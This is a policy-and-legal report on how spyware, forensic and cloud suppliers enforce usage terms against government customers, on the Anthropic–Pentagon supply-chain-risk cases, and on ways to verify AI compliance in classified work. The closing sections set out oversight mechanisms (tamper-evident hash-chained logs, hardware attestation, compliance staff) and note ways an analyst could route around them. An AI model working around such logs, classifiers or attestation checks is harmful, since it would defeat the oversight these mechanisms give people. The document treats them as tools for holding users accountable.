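Paragon Solutions, a company founded in Israel, sells governments spyware called Graphite that can take over a phone without its owner noticing. Its customers included Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies, AISE and AISI. Their contract barred them from using Graphite "against journalists and human rights activists", according to L'Indipendente's *Attivisti sorvegliati e giornalisti spiati dallo Stato italiano* (2025).

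Paragon could not check this for itself. Graphite keeps an audit log of what its users do, but the log sits on the customer's server. The customer can't delete entries from it, according to the TechCrunch article *Italian lawmakers say Italy used spyware to target phones of immigration activists*. The evidence should therefore survive, but Paragon needs the customer's permission to see it.

WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, discovered the Graphite spyware because it was reaching phones through a flaw in WhatsApp's app. The dates are in *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), a report by COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence agencies. WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, identified the flaw on 11 December and fixed it six days later. On 31 January 2025 it warned seven users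 in Italy. Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, received a warning.

Italy and Paragon agree that their relationship ended but disagree about who ended it. L'Indipendente's *Spionaggio informatico* (2025) reported on 7 February that Paragon had already cancelled the contract because the government had not answered WhatsApp's accusations. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian government reportedly admits targeting activists with spyware, ends Paragon contract* (2025) notes that the government told parliament that same month that the contract was still active. According to the committee, use of Graphite stopped on 14 February, two weeks after WhatsApp's warnings, and the contract was later terminated.

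The two sides also disagreed about who should read the logs. Paragon says it offered Italy's government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and ended the contracts when Italy declined. Italian intelligence officials replied that letting Paragon inspect their systems would damage their reputation with foreign services, according to *Graphite Caught*, a report by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto laboratory that investigates spyware. They also denied that Paragon had ended the contracts on its own.

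The committee decided to search the records itself, which it considered equivalent to Paragon's offer. On 7 May its members visited both agencies and queried Graphite's database and audit log. They also read the legal authorisations for the surveillance, which Paragon would probably never have seen. They concluded that the agencies had lawfully targeted some immigration activists, and found no sign that either agency had targeted Cancellato.

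This was a more serious check than any known check on the Pentagon's use of AI models. But Paragon's engineers would probably be better than members of parliament at noticing that something was missing from a log, and the committee lacked the powers of a full parliamentary inquiry.

The committee was checking whether the agencies had obeyed Italian law. The activists included Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia of Mediterranea, a group that rescues migrants at sea. Officials maintained that the agencies were interested in them because of irregular immigration, not human rights work. That explanation may satisfy a prosecutor, but a contract that protects human rights activists would do little to protect them if the customer could reclassify them whenever it had a lawful reason to monitor them. OpenAI's March language has a similar weakness because it depends on the analyst's purpose.

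A week after the committee approved its report, Citizen Lab published forensic evidence that Graphite had infected journalists' phones. Prosecutors have since confirmed that Cancellato was also a target, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy prosecutors confirm activists and journalist targeted with Paragon Solutions spyware*. The government denies involvement, and the finding does not by itself show who operated the spyware.

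Paragon never proved a breach. Its statement of 19 June, quoted in LaPresse's *Spyware case, Paragon for questions about journalist surveillance ask Italy* (2025), refers only to "suspected misuse". If its account is right, it treated Italy's refusal to allow a check as reason enough to leave, much as the State Department fails arms buyers that won't answer its questions. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) warns that Paragon has a commercial interest in giving this account.

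After Paragon took the dispute public, the committee voted to reserve the right to declassify the company's closed-door testimony, according to Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy's intel committee to declassify spyware hearing*. A supplier that argues with an intelligence customer has to expect this, because the government's side can choose which secrets to release, while the supplier usually has to keep them all.

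### Cellebrite and Serbia

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells police forces tools that unlock phones and copy their contents. Its terms require customers to use the tools lawfully. Police operate the tools on their own premises, so Cellebrite does not normally see whose phones they have unlocked.

In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and the country's security agency had used Cellebrite's tools on journalists and activists, and in some cases then installed spyware. Police had stopped one of them, the journalist Slaviša Milanov, in February 2024 and taken him to a station, where he had to leave his phone at reception. He later noticed that its settings had changed. Amnesty's technicians found traces of Cellebrite's tool and a previously unknown spyware program, which they named NoviSpy.

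Serbia's security agency dismissed Amnesty's report. Cellebrite investigated, and on 25 February 2025, ten weeks after the report, it announced that it had stopped the customers involved from using its products. It did not name the customers or publish its evidence.

Three days later Amnesty described another case. On 25 December, nine days after its first report, Serbian authorities had used a Cellebrite tool to break into the phone of a student protester. So the customer had carried on while its supplier was investigating. A power to suspend service during an investigation might have prevented this, but using it would risk punishing an innocent customer.

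Amnesty also shared its technical findings with Google, which makes the Android software on the student's phone. Google's engineers identified flaws that the tool exploited, and developers began to fix them. Serbia's misuse therefore made the product less useful to Cellebrite's other customers, which gives the company a commercial reason to care whether customers follow its rules.

Cutting off a customer that already has the tool may not stop its use. Cellebrite announced in March 2021 that it would no longer sell to Russia and Belarus, but in 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Russian investigators were still using its products. Without updates, the tools gradually become less useful because they can't unlock newer phones. An AI model on a customer's own computers would probably stay useful for longer.

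### NSO Group

NSO Group, also from Israel, makes Pegasus, spyware that governments have used against journalists, activists and politicians. Its contracts restrict Pegasus to investigations of terrorism and serious crime. NSO has long said that its customers operate Pegasus and that it can't see whom they target, although customers must hand over their logs if NSO investigates them.

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 after finding that Pegasus had used its servers to attack about 1,400 phones that spring. According to court filings that became public in November 2024, a customer entered a phone number and NSO's system carried out the rest of the attack. WhatsApp therefore argued that NSO, not its customers, was carrying out the attacks.

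The filings undermine NSO's image as a distant supplier, but they don't quite prove that its staff knew who the targets were. A company can run an automatic system without watching what goes through it, as most cloud providers do. But NSO admitted in the case that it had disconnected ten government customers for misusing Pegasus, so whatever it normally saw, it could find out enough to cut a customer off when it decided to.

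A federal judge found NSO liable for hacking in December 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later reduced the total to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The case was about what NSO did to WhatsApp, and nobody asked a court to enforce the promises NSO's customers had made to it.

NSO acted most clearly on those promises in a case involving Dubai. In 2021 the High Court in London published its finding that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, had used Pegasus on the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during a dispute over their children. In August 2020 an NSO manager had called Cherie Blair, a British lawyer who advised the company, and asked her to warn Haya's lawyer, Fiona Shackleton. A Citizen Lab researcher independently discovered the hacking at about the same time. NSO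 told the court that it had ended the customer's contract. The sheikh denied the hacking.

Suppliers sometimes resume work for a customer they have cut off. The New York Times reported in 2021 that NSO had cancelled its Saudi contract after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. NSO resumed work for the kingdom in 2019, and the newspaper reported that the Israeli government had encouraged it. NSO needs Israel's permission to export Pegasus, so it would have been hard for the company to refuse.

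### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

Israel seems to have anticipated that a cloud supplier might do what Microsoft did. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud services to the government, including the defence ministry. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the contract forbids both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that suspended or restricted access could face financial penalties.

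Globes reports more tentatively that the two companies are believed to have accepted protections that make it hard for them to cancel. Google has said that the ministries using its commercial cloud agree to follow its acceptable-use policy. Both claims could be true, since a customer can promise to follow a policy even if the supplier has no right to cut it off for breaking that promise.

Google also seems to have agreed to let some of its staff keep information from its management. The Intercept reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that the contract provided for a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who could receive government information they were not allowed to share with the rest of Google. Before signing, the company had worried that it would be able to see little of what Israel did with its services.

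Nobody has publicly established that Israel broke Google's or Amazon's terms under Nimbus, so Nimbus is not a case of a supplier tolerating a known breach. But if Unit 8200 moved its recordings to Amazon, and the reported clause covers them, Amazon could find the same pattern that Microsoft found in its billing records and have no right to disable any services.

### The cases compared

| Customer and supplier | Term | What the supplier could see | Who found the problem | Supplier's response | What the customer did next |
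|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200, Microsoft | No mass surveillance of civilians | Storage and services used, but not content; engineers worked with the unit | Journalists, with inside sources | Disabled some services after 50 days | Moved its data before the shut-off |
| Italy, Paragon | No use on journalists or human rights activists | Nothing without the customer's logs | WhatsApp and Citizen Lab | Use stopped after two weeks; both sides claim a part in ending the contract | Refused Paragon's check; a parliamentary committee searched the logs |
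| Serbia, Cellebrite | Lawful use | Little, since police run the tool | Amnesty | Stopped the customers' use after ten weeks | Broke into another phone before the suspension |
| Dubai, NSO | Terrorism and serious crime only | Disputed; could demand logs | NSO and Citizen Lab, separately | Had a victim warned, and ended the contract | Denied the hacking |
| Israel, Google and Amazon | Reported ban on cutting off the customer | Reportedly little | No established breach | None known | Moved more defence work to them |

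### Do outsiders usually find the breach?

Outsiders found the breach or suspected breach in the first three cases in the table, and Citizen Lab found the Dubai hacking without NSO's help. But to investigate Unit 8200, the Guardian and its partners relied on leaked documents and sources from both Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Some people at Microsoft already knew some of what the Guardian reported, but the information reached the company's leaders through the newspaper.

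The phone cases were different because the surveillance left traces on devices the government did not control. Milanov could hand his phone to Amnesty, and WhatsApp could examine its own servers. A search of purchased phone location data would leave outsiders as little to examine as Claude's reported use in Iran did. A breach of OpenAI's surveillance terms would therefore be more like the Unit 8200 case, and outsiders would probably learn of it only if somebody disclosed it.

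Suppliers sometimes find misuse first. OpenAI and Anthropic caught government-linked accounts misusing their ordinary commercial services, where the companies could read the prompts. NSO's warning to Shackleton may be another example, though it is not clear how the company learned of the hacking.

The pattern also partly reflects which cases become public. Journalists and researchers publish the breaches they find, while a supplier that finds one has good reason to settle the matter privately. Outsiders learned of NSO's ten disconnected customers only because WhatsApp took the company to court. Most of those customers, and whoever first noticed what they were doing, remain unnamed. Breaches that nobody discovered are missing altogether. These cases are therefore not evidence that outsiders find most breaches, or that suppliers usually respond when someone finds one.

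### When do suppliers act?

One might expect suppliers to act when they control the service and can afford to lose the customer, and Microsoft's case fits. It could disable the services from its own data centres, and it expected Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, less than 0.1% of its total revenue over such a period. It also kept the rest of the ministry's business.

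Suppliers can act on a breach even when they have little control over their products. Paragon and Cellebrite both did, although Paragon could not see Graphite's logs and Serbian police held Cellebrite's tools. Control mostly affects how well a cut-off works, but it does not guarantee success. Microsoft had full control of its servers, and Unit 8200 still left with its data.

A supplier's ability to bear the loss of a customer explains more. Serbia is a small market for Cellebrite, which sells in more than 100 countries. Italy was probably harder for Paragon to give up, but the company had marketed itself as a more responsible alternative to NSO, and a scandal over journalists threatened that reputation everywhere. NSO's return to Saudi Arabia also fits this explanation, because Saudi Arabia was a valuable customer and Israel wanted the relationship to continue.

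Publicity could explain much of this too. Microsoft, Paragon and Cellebrite all acted after a public accusation that made the customer harder to keep. Microsoft's employees were protesting, its investors were asking questions, and Globes reports that the company feared legal trouble in Europe because the data was stored there. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of a small loss from that of a public scandal.

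All of these suppliers were also dealing with a foreign government. An American company restricted an Israeli unit, and companies founded in Israel stopped serving agencies in Italy, Serbia and Dubai. Suppliers do sometimes confront governments more openly. A German software company took the US Navy to court over unlicensed copies, but it wanted to be paid. OpenAI would have to cut off its own government over how officials used the product. The closest parallel is NSO's work for Saudi Arabia. NSO's own government wanted that work to continue, and it did.

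## What legal rights does a supplier have against its own government?

Microsoft switched off Unit 8200's services without asking a court. Whether OpenAI may do the same to the Pentagon depends on American contract law, which treats the government differently from other customers. A supplier can usually sue the government for money, but a judge is much less likely to order an agency to stop misusing a product. The Anthropic cases also show that a supplier that insists on its terms can lose far more than the contract.

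### What kind of agreement is it?

The AI deals of 2025 were "other transactions" for prototypes, not ordinary procurement contracts. The text OpenAI published in February and March 2026 amends one of these agreements, so it probably has the same form. A successful prototype can lead to an ordinary production contract without a new competition, so the form may change.

Under an ordinary contract, a supplier with a complaint follows the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. It first submits a claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the customer. If the officer rejects the claim, the supplier can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year.

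The Pentagon's guide to other transactions acknowledges that this act doesn't cover them. The two sides write their own dispute procedure, and a supplier that can't resolve a dispute that way can probably still sue in the Court of Federal Claims. OpenAI has not published its disputes clause, so outsiders don't know who would first decide whether the search of Ohio phones broke the contract.

A supplier that reaches the government only through another company normally can't sue the government for breach of contract. Anthropic was in this weaker position because, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's platform partners, rather than the Pentagon itself, had agreed to the usage policy. Anthropic could have brought a claim against a partner such as Palantir over what Palantir's customer had done, or asked the partner to sue the Pentagon on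 its behalf. A company that depends on defence work would be reluctant to sue the Pentagon.

### Which licence terms survive a federal purchase?

Federal rules have long told agencies to buy commercial software on the seller's usual licence, unless its terms conflict with federal law or the agency's needs. A usage policy is therefore not void just because the customer is the government. But several common licence terms don't survive:

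- A promise to cover the supplier's legal costs, because officials may not commit money that Congress hasn't provided.
- Automatic renewal, for much the same reason.
- A choice of state law or a state's courts.
- Compulsory arbitration, unless the agency has authorised it.

The GSA's standard clause for commercial suppliers also stops a supplier from changing the government's rights by updating its terms after the sale. AI developers often revise their usage policies, but a red line that OpenAI added next year would not bind an agency that had already bought under this clause unless the agency signed an amendment.

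GSA's clause is a fair guide to what government lawyers expect, though it does not govern the Pentagon's prototype agreements. It allows a supplier to have an audit right, at the supplier's own expense. If an audit finds a discrepancy, the supplier may bill the agency, which need not pay until any dispute is over. That works when a supplier finds 500 users on a licence for 300, but if OpenAI found an analyst tracing Americans' phones, it would have no obvious charge to bill.

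These rules allow an agency to agree to a broader audit right but do not require it to. On a classified network, the Pentagon would also have to clear the auditor.

### Must the supplier keep working during a dispute?

The standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires the supplier to "proceed diligently" with its work until the dispute is resolved. Under GSA's more explicit clause, a supplier that thinks an agency has broken its licence may not suspend the agency's rights on its own authority, and must keep performing while it pursues a claim.

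Developers such as OpenAI can block an ordinary user first and hear the appeal afterwards. Under GSA's clause, however, the analyst could keep using the model during the legal dispute, perhaps for years.

As an exception, a supplier may stop work if the government commits a serious breach, which lawyers call a material breach. But if a court later decided that the breach was minor, or that a single search didn't count as "tracking", the supplier would be in default. The Pentagon could then end the contract and charge the supplier the extra cost of a replacement.

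OpenAI could lose its right to end the contract if it carries on as normal, so a careful lawyer would probably tell it to protest in writing, reserve its rights and keep the service running. An other transaction agreement need not include the duty to keep working, so OpenAI may have negotiated a right to suspend the service. If it did, that clause would be more useful to it than most of the wording it has published.

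### Why courts usually award money

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent, which Congress gives by statute. For contracts, the main statute is the Tucker Act of 1887, which lets people claim money in what is now the Court of Federal Claims. That court generally can't order an agency to keep a contractual promise. Other federal courts can order agencies to obey the law, but they turn away cases that are really about a contract.

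OpenAI could try to avoid this by arguing that the phone search broke a surveillance law as well as its contract. It would then have to show that the search had harmed OpenAI. The people whose homes the analyst found would have a better claim, if they ever learned of the search.

The closest a supplier can get to an order against the government is a ruling on what the contract means. In *Alliant Techsystems v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court accepted that the Court of Federal Claims can interpret a disputed term even when the supplier isn't asking for money. A judgment that one search of Americans' phone locations counts as "tracking" would be valuable because officials usually follow such rulings. But the court's power to issue them comes from the Contract Disputes Act, which probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's agreement.

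Money is a poor remedy for this kind of breach. Contract damages compensate a supplier for its loss, and OpenAI loses nothing when an analyst uses its model to find a house in Ohio. If it charges by use, it earns a little. The company might lose customers after a scandal, but it would have to prove how many left and why. Without that proof, it could win the case and receive only nominal damages.

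### Bitmanagement and the US Navy

Bitmanagement, a small German company, had an easier claim because it sold copies and could price each one. The Navy had bought 119 licences through a reseller for Bitmanagement's program BS Contact Geo, which it used to display three-dimensional scenes. It then wanted to put the program on many more computers while limiting how many people used it at once. Bitmanagement went along with this on the understanding that the Navy would count simultaneous users with a tracking tool called Flexera.

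From 2013 the Navy installed the program on hundreds of thousands of computers. It did not use Flexera to track them as agreed.

Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and claimed about $596 million. It had sold through a reseller and had no written contract with the Navy, so it relied on copyright law, which allows a claim against the government without one. The only remedy under the statute is money, so Bitmanagement could not have obtained a court order to remove the program.

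The company lost in 2019, when the Court of Federal Claims found that its conduct had implied permission for the Navy's copying. In 2021 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in such cases, agreed that the Navy had an implied licence but held that tracking was a condition of it. The Navy had not met that condition, so its copying was infringement.

Bitmanagement did much worse on damages. The court based the award on what the two sides would have agreed to in advance, given how few people actually used the program, rather than charging the Navy for every computer. It priced 100 licences at $350 each and another 597 users at $200 each, for a total of $154,400, or about $1 for every $3,900 in the original claim. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025, eight and a half years after the company sued.

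The tracking condition is the most useful part of the case for an AI developer. Bitmanagement only had to show that the Navy hadn't tracked the program's users. It didn't have to prove that too many people had used the program at once, which would have been hard without the missing records. If OpenAI let the Pentagon use its model only on the condition that the Pentagon kept full logs, missing logs could be a breach regardless of what the analyst was trying to do.

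A developer would still struggle to use Bitmanagement's legal argument. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played an online game automatically, another appeals court held that breaking a licence term is copyright infringement only if the act involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. An analyst who sends a forbidden prompt to OpenAI's servers doesn't copy anything that belongs to OpenAI. The argument would work better against a customer that made unauthorised copies of a model's files. Even then, the court would have to set a price without an existing one to refer to, because OpenAI doesn't sell a licence for tracking Americans.

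### When the evidence is secret

Bitmanagement knew what the Navy had done, but a supplier may not know what the government has done in classified work. In a case about such work, the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report.

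*General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) shows that the state secrets privilege can prevent courts from resolving a contract claim. The Navy had cancelled its A-12 stealth aircraft project and blamed two contractors for the delays. The contractors replied that the government had failed to share what it already knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that argument without exposing secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood when the case began, and the contractors kept the money they had already received.

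The same result would not help OpenAI. If a court refused to decide whether the search was deliberate because it could not look at the analyst's assignment, the Pentagon would still be using the model. An older rule, from *Totten v. United States* (1876), goes further and bars lawsuits over contracts that are themselves secret, such as an agreement to spy. OpenAI's contract is public knowledge, so that rule probably wouldn't block its whole case, though it might bar claims over a secret agreement with an intelligence agency.

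Courts handle classified material, which judges can read in private. A court might need little secret evidence to decide who was using the model or whether the Pentagon had delivered a promised report, but it would need a great deal to decide what the analyst meant to do.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Before a court hears any of these arguments, the Pentagon can make them riskier for a supplier to pursue. At the meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that if it kept its two restrictions, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without them.

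Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the President require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other work. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of $10,000.

It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act can remove a usage restriction. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were regular terms, since they had applied to the Pentagon's use from the start. Its argument that it didn't supply what the Pentagon wanted would have been weaker, because the restrictions existed only in the contract and the Pentagon would have been asking for the same model on different terms.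 That argument would have better fit an order to retrain Claude to refuse less, which would have been a demand for a different product.

Hegseth never used the act against Anthropic, so no court has answered the question. President Trump made a broader threat on 27 February, when he wrote that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" if Anthropic was not helpful while agencies moved to other models. A developer that wants to leave at once has to consider both threats.

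### Two designations under two laws

On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes that define the risk differently. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
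| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September |

Lawfare traces the older law to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

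Hegseth had gone much further in a social media post on 27 February, writing that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government later conceded in court that he had no legal authority for this. By then, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted it with worries about the dispute, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

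### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In his memorandum, Michael justified the designation partly by saying that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government answered that it would have done the same because Anthropic refused the contract term, even if the company had said nothing publicly.

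Lin rejected that answer because of how the Pentagon had behaved. It had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and given the company a Top Secret clearance during that time. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth also implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a danger to national security.

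She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. Much of the memorandum was based on the assumption that the company could access a deployed model, and Anthropic could have corrected that mistake immediately.

Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly refuses a term. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote this assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure, such as buying from someone else.

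The judge set the designation aside, but her ruling gives Anthropic no right to the Pentagon's business. The department can still end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the government in the other case, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The concern is reasonable, since a commander can't rely on a tool that may become unavailable halfway through an operation. It justifies refusing to buy from a supplier with unacceptable terms, but it is a much weaker reason to tell other companies to avoid that supplier altogether.

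### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had leaned toward the government in April, when it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war.

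In September two of the same three judges ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Bot Mutiny sets out its reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. It doesn't require a bad motive, so the majority could accept that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and still find a risk.

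Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a study of every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It also treated the lack of advance notice as harmless, because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's materials, replied to them and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

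Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deception and subversion. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to apply to a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

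Her reading seems better, because most software refuses to do something by design, and under the majority's definition any such design could be a security risk. The broader wording of the text does support the majority, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law had "an adversary". Because the two laws are worded differently, the courts did not contradict each other on the meaning of a statute, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin found that the Pentagon acted to punish speech, while the majority found that it acted because a negotiation had failed.

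The majority's reasoning could hurt OpenAI more than it hurt Anthropic. Anthropic could influence only the next version of Claude, while OpenAI says it runs the Pentagon's service itself and can update the classifiers at any time. That control makes OpenAI's policy easier to enforce, but it also makes it easier to describe OpenAI as a company that may "deny" the system's function. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's arrangement and has shown no sign of treating it as a threat, but it also approved Anthropic's restrictions at first.

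### Where the cases stand, and what they left open

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the court to grant it and points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. If the court rehears the case, it would normally set aside the September judgment before reaching its own. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

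In California, the government had appealed an earlier, temporary order that Lin issued in March. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both cases could take years to finish, and either could reach the Supreme Court.

Neither court decided whether a developer can enforce a usage restriction against the government, even one the government has accepted. Nobody in either case claimed that the Pentagon had broken Anthropic's policy. The judges had to decide what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that won't change its terms. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" to describe Anthropic's lack of technical control, and she did not rule that the limit was enforceable.

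Pentagon officials spent months trying to remove the two prohibitions, which suggests that they thought the prohibitions might bind them. If they had considered the prohibitions unenforceable, it would have been simpler to sign and ignore them. But they may also have feared a public argument, or a model that refused requests, so their behaviour is only weak evidence about the law.

Both courts treated advocacy about AI safety as protected speech, so the rulings give a developer some protection if it publicly criticises, for example, the Pentagon's surveillance policy. The First Amendment would not protect a developer that revealed a classified breach. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer would also lose its protection in practice if the Pentagon could point to a disputed contract term as the real reason for excluding it.

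### Could OpenAI terminate the contract?

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement with the Pentagon if the Pentagon breached it, as it could with any customer that violates its terms. That is roughly right for an ordinary commercial contract, provided the breach is serious. The published parts of the Pentagon agreement include no termination clause, so OpenAI's right to terminate may be broader or narrower than the company implies.

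If OpenAI concluded that the office had deliberately traced Americans' phones, it would have to show a serious breach without access to the analyst's assignment, which the Pentagon holds. A single search might not release OpenAI from the usual duty to keep working, if the agreement contained one.

Even if OpenAI were right on the law, the government could still designate it under the 2018 statute, issue it an order under the Defense Production Act, or both. The government expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months after declaring the company a risk, so even a supplier the Pentagon wanted to drop might not be able to leave immediately.

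If OpenAI runs the servers, as it says it does, it could end the service itself and leave the Pentagon to sue. But OpenAI could use this power only once, and everyone on the contract would lose their tools, including people filling out travel forms and analysts hunting foreign agents, along with the office that broke the rule.

A right to suspend service to one office would be easier to use and to defend. OpenAI's national security principles say that it may narrow or suspend a partnership, but OpenAI wrote those principles itself, so they would bind the Pentagon only if the contract included them. Termination could not undo the search, because the analyst would still have the list of names. The contract would not require the Pentagon to delete that list unless OpenAI had negotiated that term before signing.

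## What arrangement could verify compliance in classified work, and who should run it?

OpenAI would have to write any system of checks into the contract before the Pentagon's analysts started using its model. Most parts of such a system already exist in arms sales, software engineering or corporate settlements, but no developer has published a complete one for an AI model on a classified network.

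### Rules that a stranger could check

An auditor can't check compliance with a rule if nobody agrees on what its key words mean. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University says that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says that any mass data collection is mass surveillance "by simple definition" once someone asks an AI to look at it. A ban based on that definition would stop a lot of ordinary intelligence work.

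Rules are easier to check when they concern facts that leave a record. Instead of banning "deliberate tracking", OpenAI's contract could forbid analysts from matching location data to names or home addresses in the United States unless the job carries the number of a written legal authorisation. The auditor of the Ohio search would then look for that number rather than work out what the analyst intended.

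For weapons, the contract could require a named officer to approve each target and record what evidence they examined. Asaro's discussion of Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems gives a reason for wanting such records. The systems reportedly generated huge target lists for a person to approve, so they fell outside a narrow definition of autonomous weapons even though software had done most of the targeting.

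Precise rules have drawbacks too. An analyst could get around the rule by asking the model for street corners and having a colleague find the names by hand. The rule might also block harmless work, such as finding which of a base's own staff live in a flood zone. And an authorisation number proves that someone approved the search, not that the approval was lawful.

### Separate compliance staff

OpenAI's embedded engineers would keep installing and repairing tools. A few other cleared employees would read alerts, collect signed statements from the engineers about what they had seen, and deal with the auditor. These employees would answer to a board committee, since inspectors report more honestly when the people they inspect don't control their pay.

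The contract would have to list compliance checking as part of the work, to give these employees a need to know.

This part is slow and fairly expensive, because cleared staff are scarce. Analysts may also talk less freely to engineers who sign statements.

### Logs that nobody can secretly edit

The Pentagon would reasonably refuse to send its prompts to OpenAI's headquarters, so the logs would stay on the government's network. OpenAI would then need some assurance that nobody had altered them.

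Software engineers solve this problem with a hash chain. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a different string. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who changes or deletes an entry must also recompute every later hash. If the system sends its latest hash to the auditor and OpenAI once a day, they can detect any later change to the entries logged up to that point. The hash doesn't reveal the prompts, provided the system mixes random data into each entry so that nobody can work them out by guessing.

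The computation is trivial, but it is harder to persuade security officers to let even a short string leave a classified network every day. The contract should also treat a missing hash, or a gap in the numbering of entries, as a breach in itself, like the Navy's failure to track users in the Bitmanagement case.

A hash chain can't protect records that the system never made, and if an analyst enters a false purpose, the chain will preserve it unchanged.

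### Proof that the agreed software is running

Someone could also replace the logging software or remove a classifier, which hardware attestation can reveal. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment as a hardware-backed protected area for running sensitive code. Phones already use such areas for biometric authentication. Remote attestation lets someone who can't inspect the machine verify which program it is running.

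Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for testing AI models when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. It works as follows:

1. The protected area starts from a known software image. A chip measures the image and signs the measurement with a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check the measurement against the approved one. They then send in the model and the test in encrypted form, so neither sees the other's material.
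3. The protected area runs the test and releases one overall result, signed together with the hashes of the model and the test.
4. When someone later uses the model, the system checks that its hash still matches, and attaches a proof to each answer.

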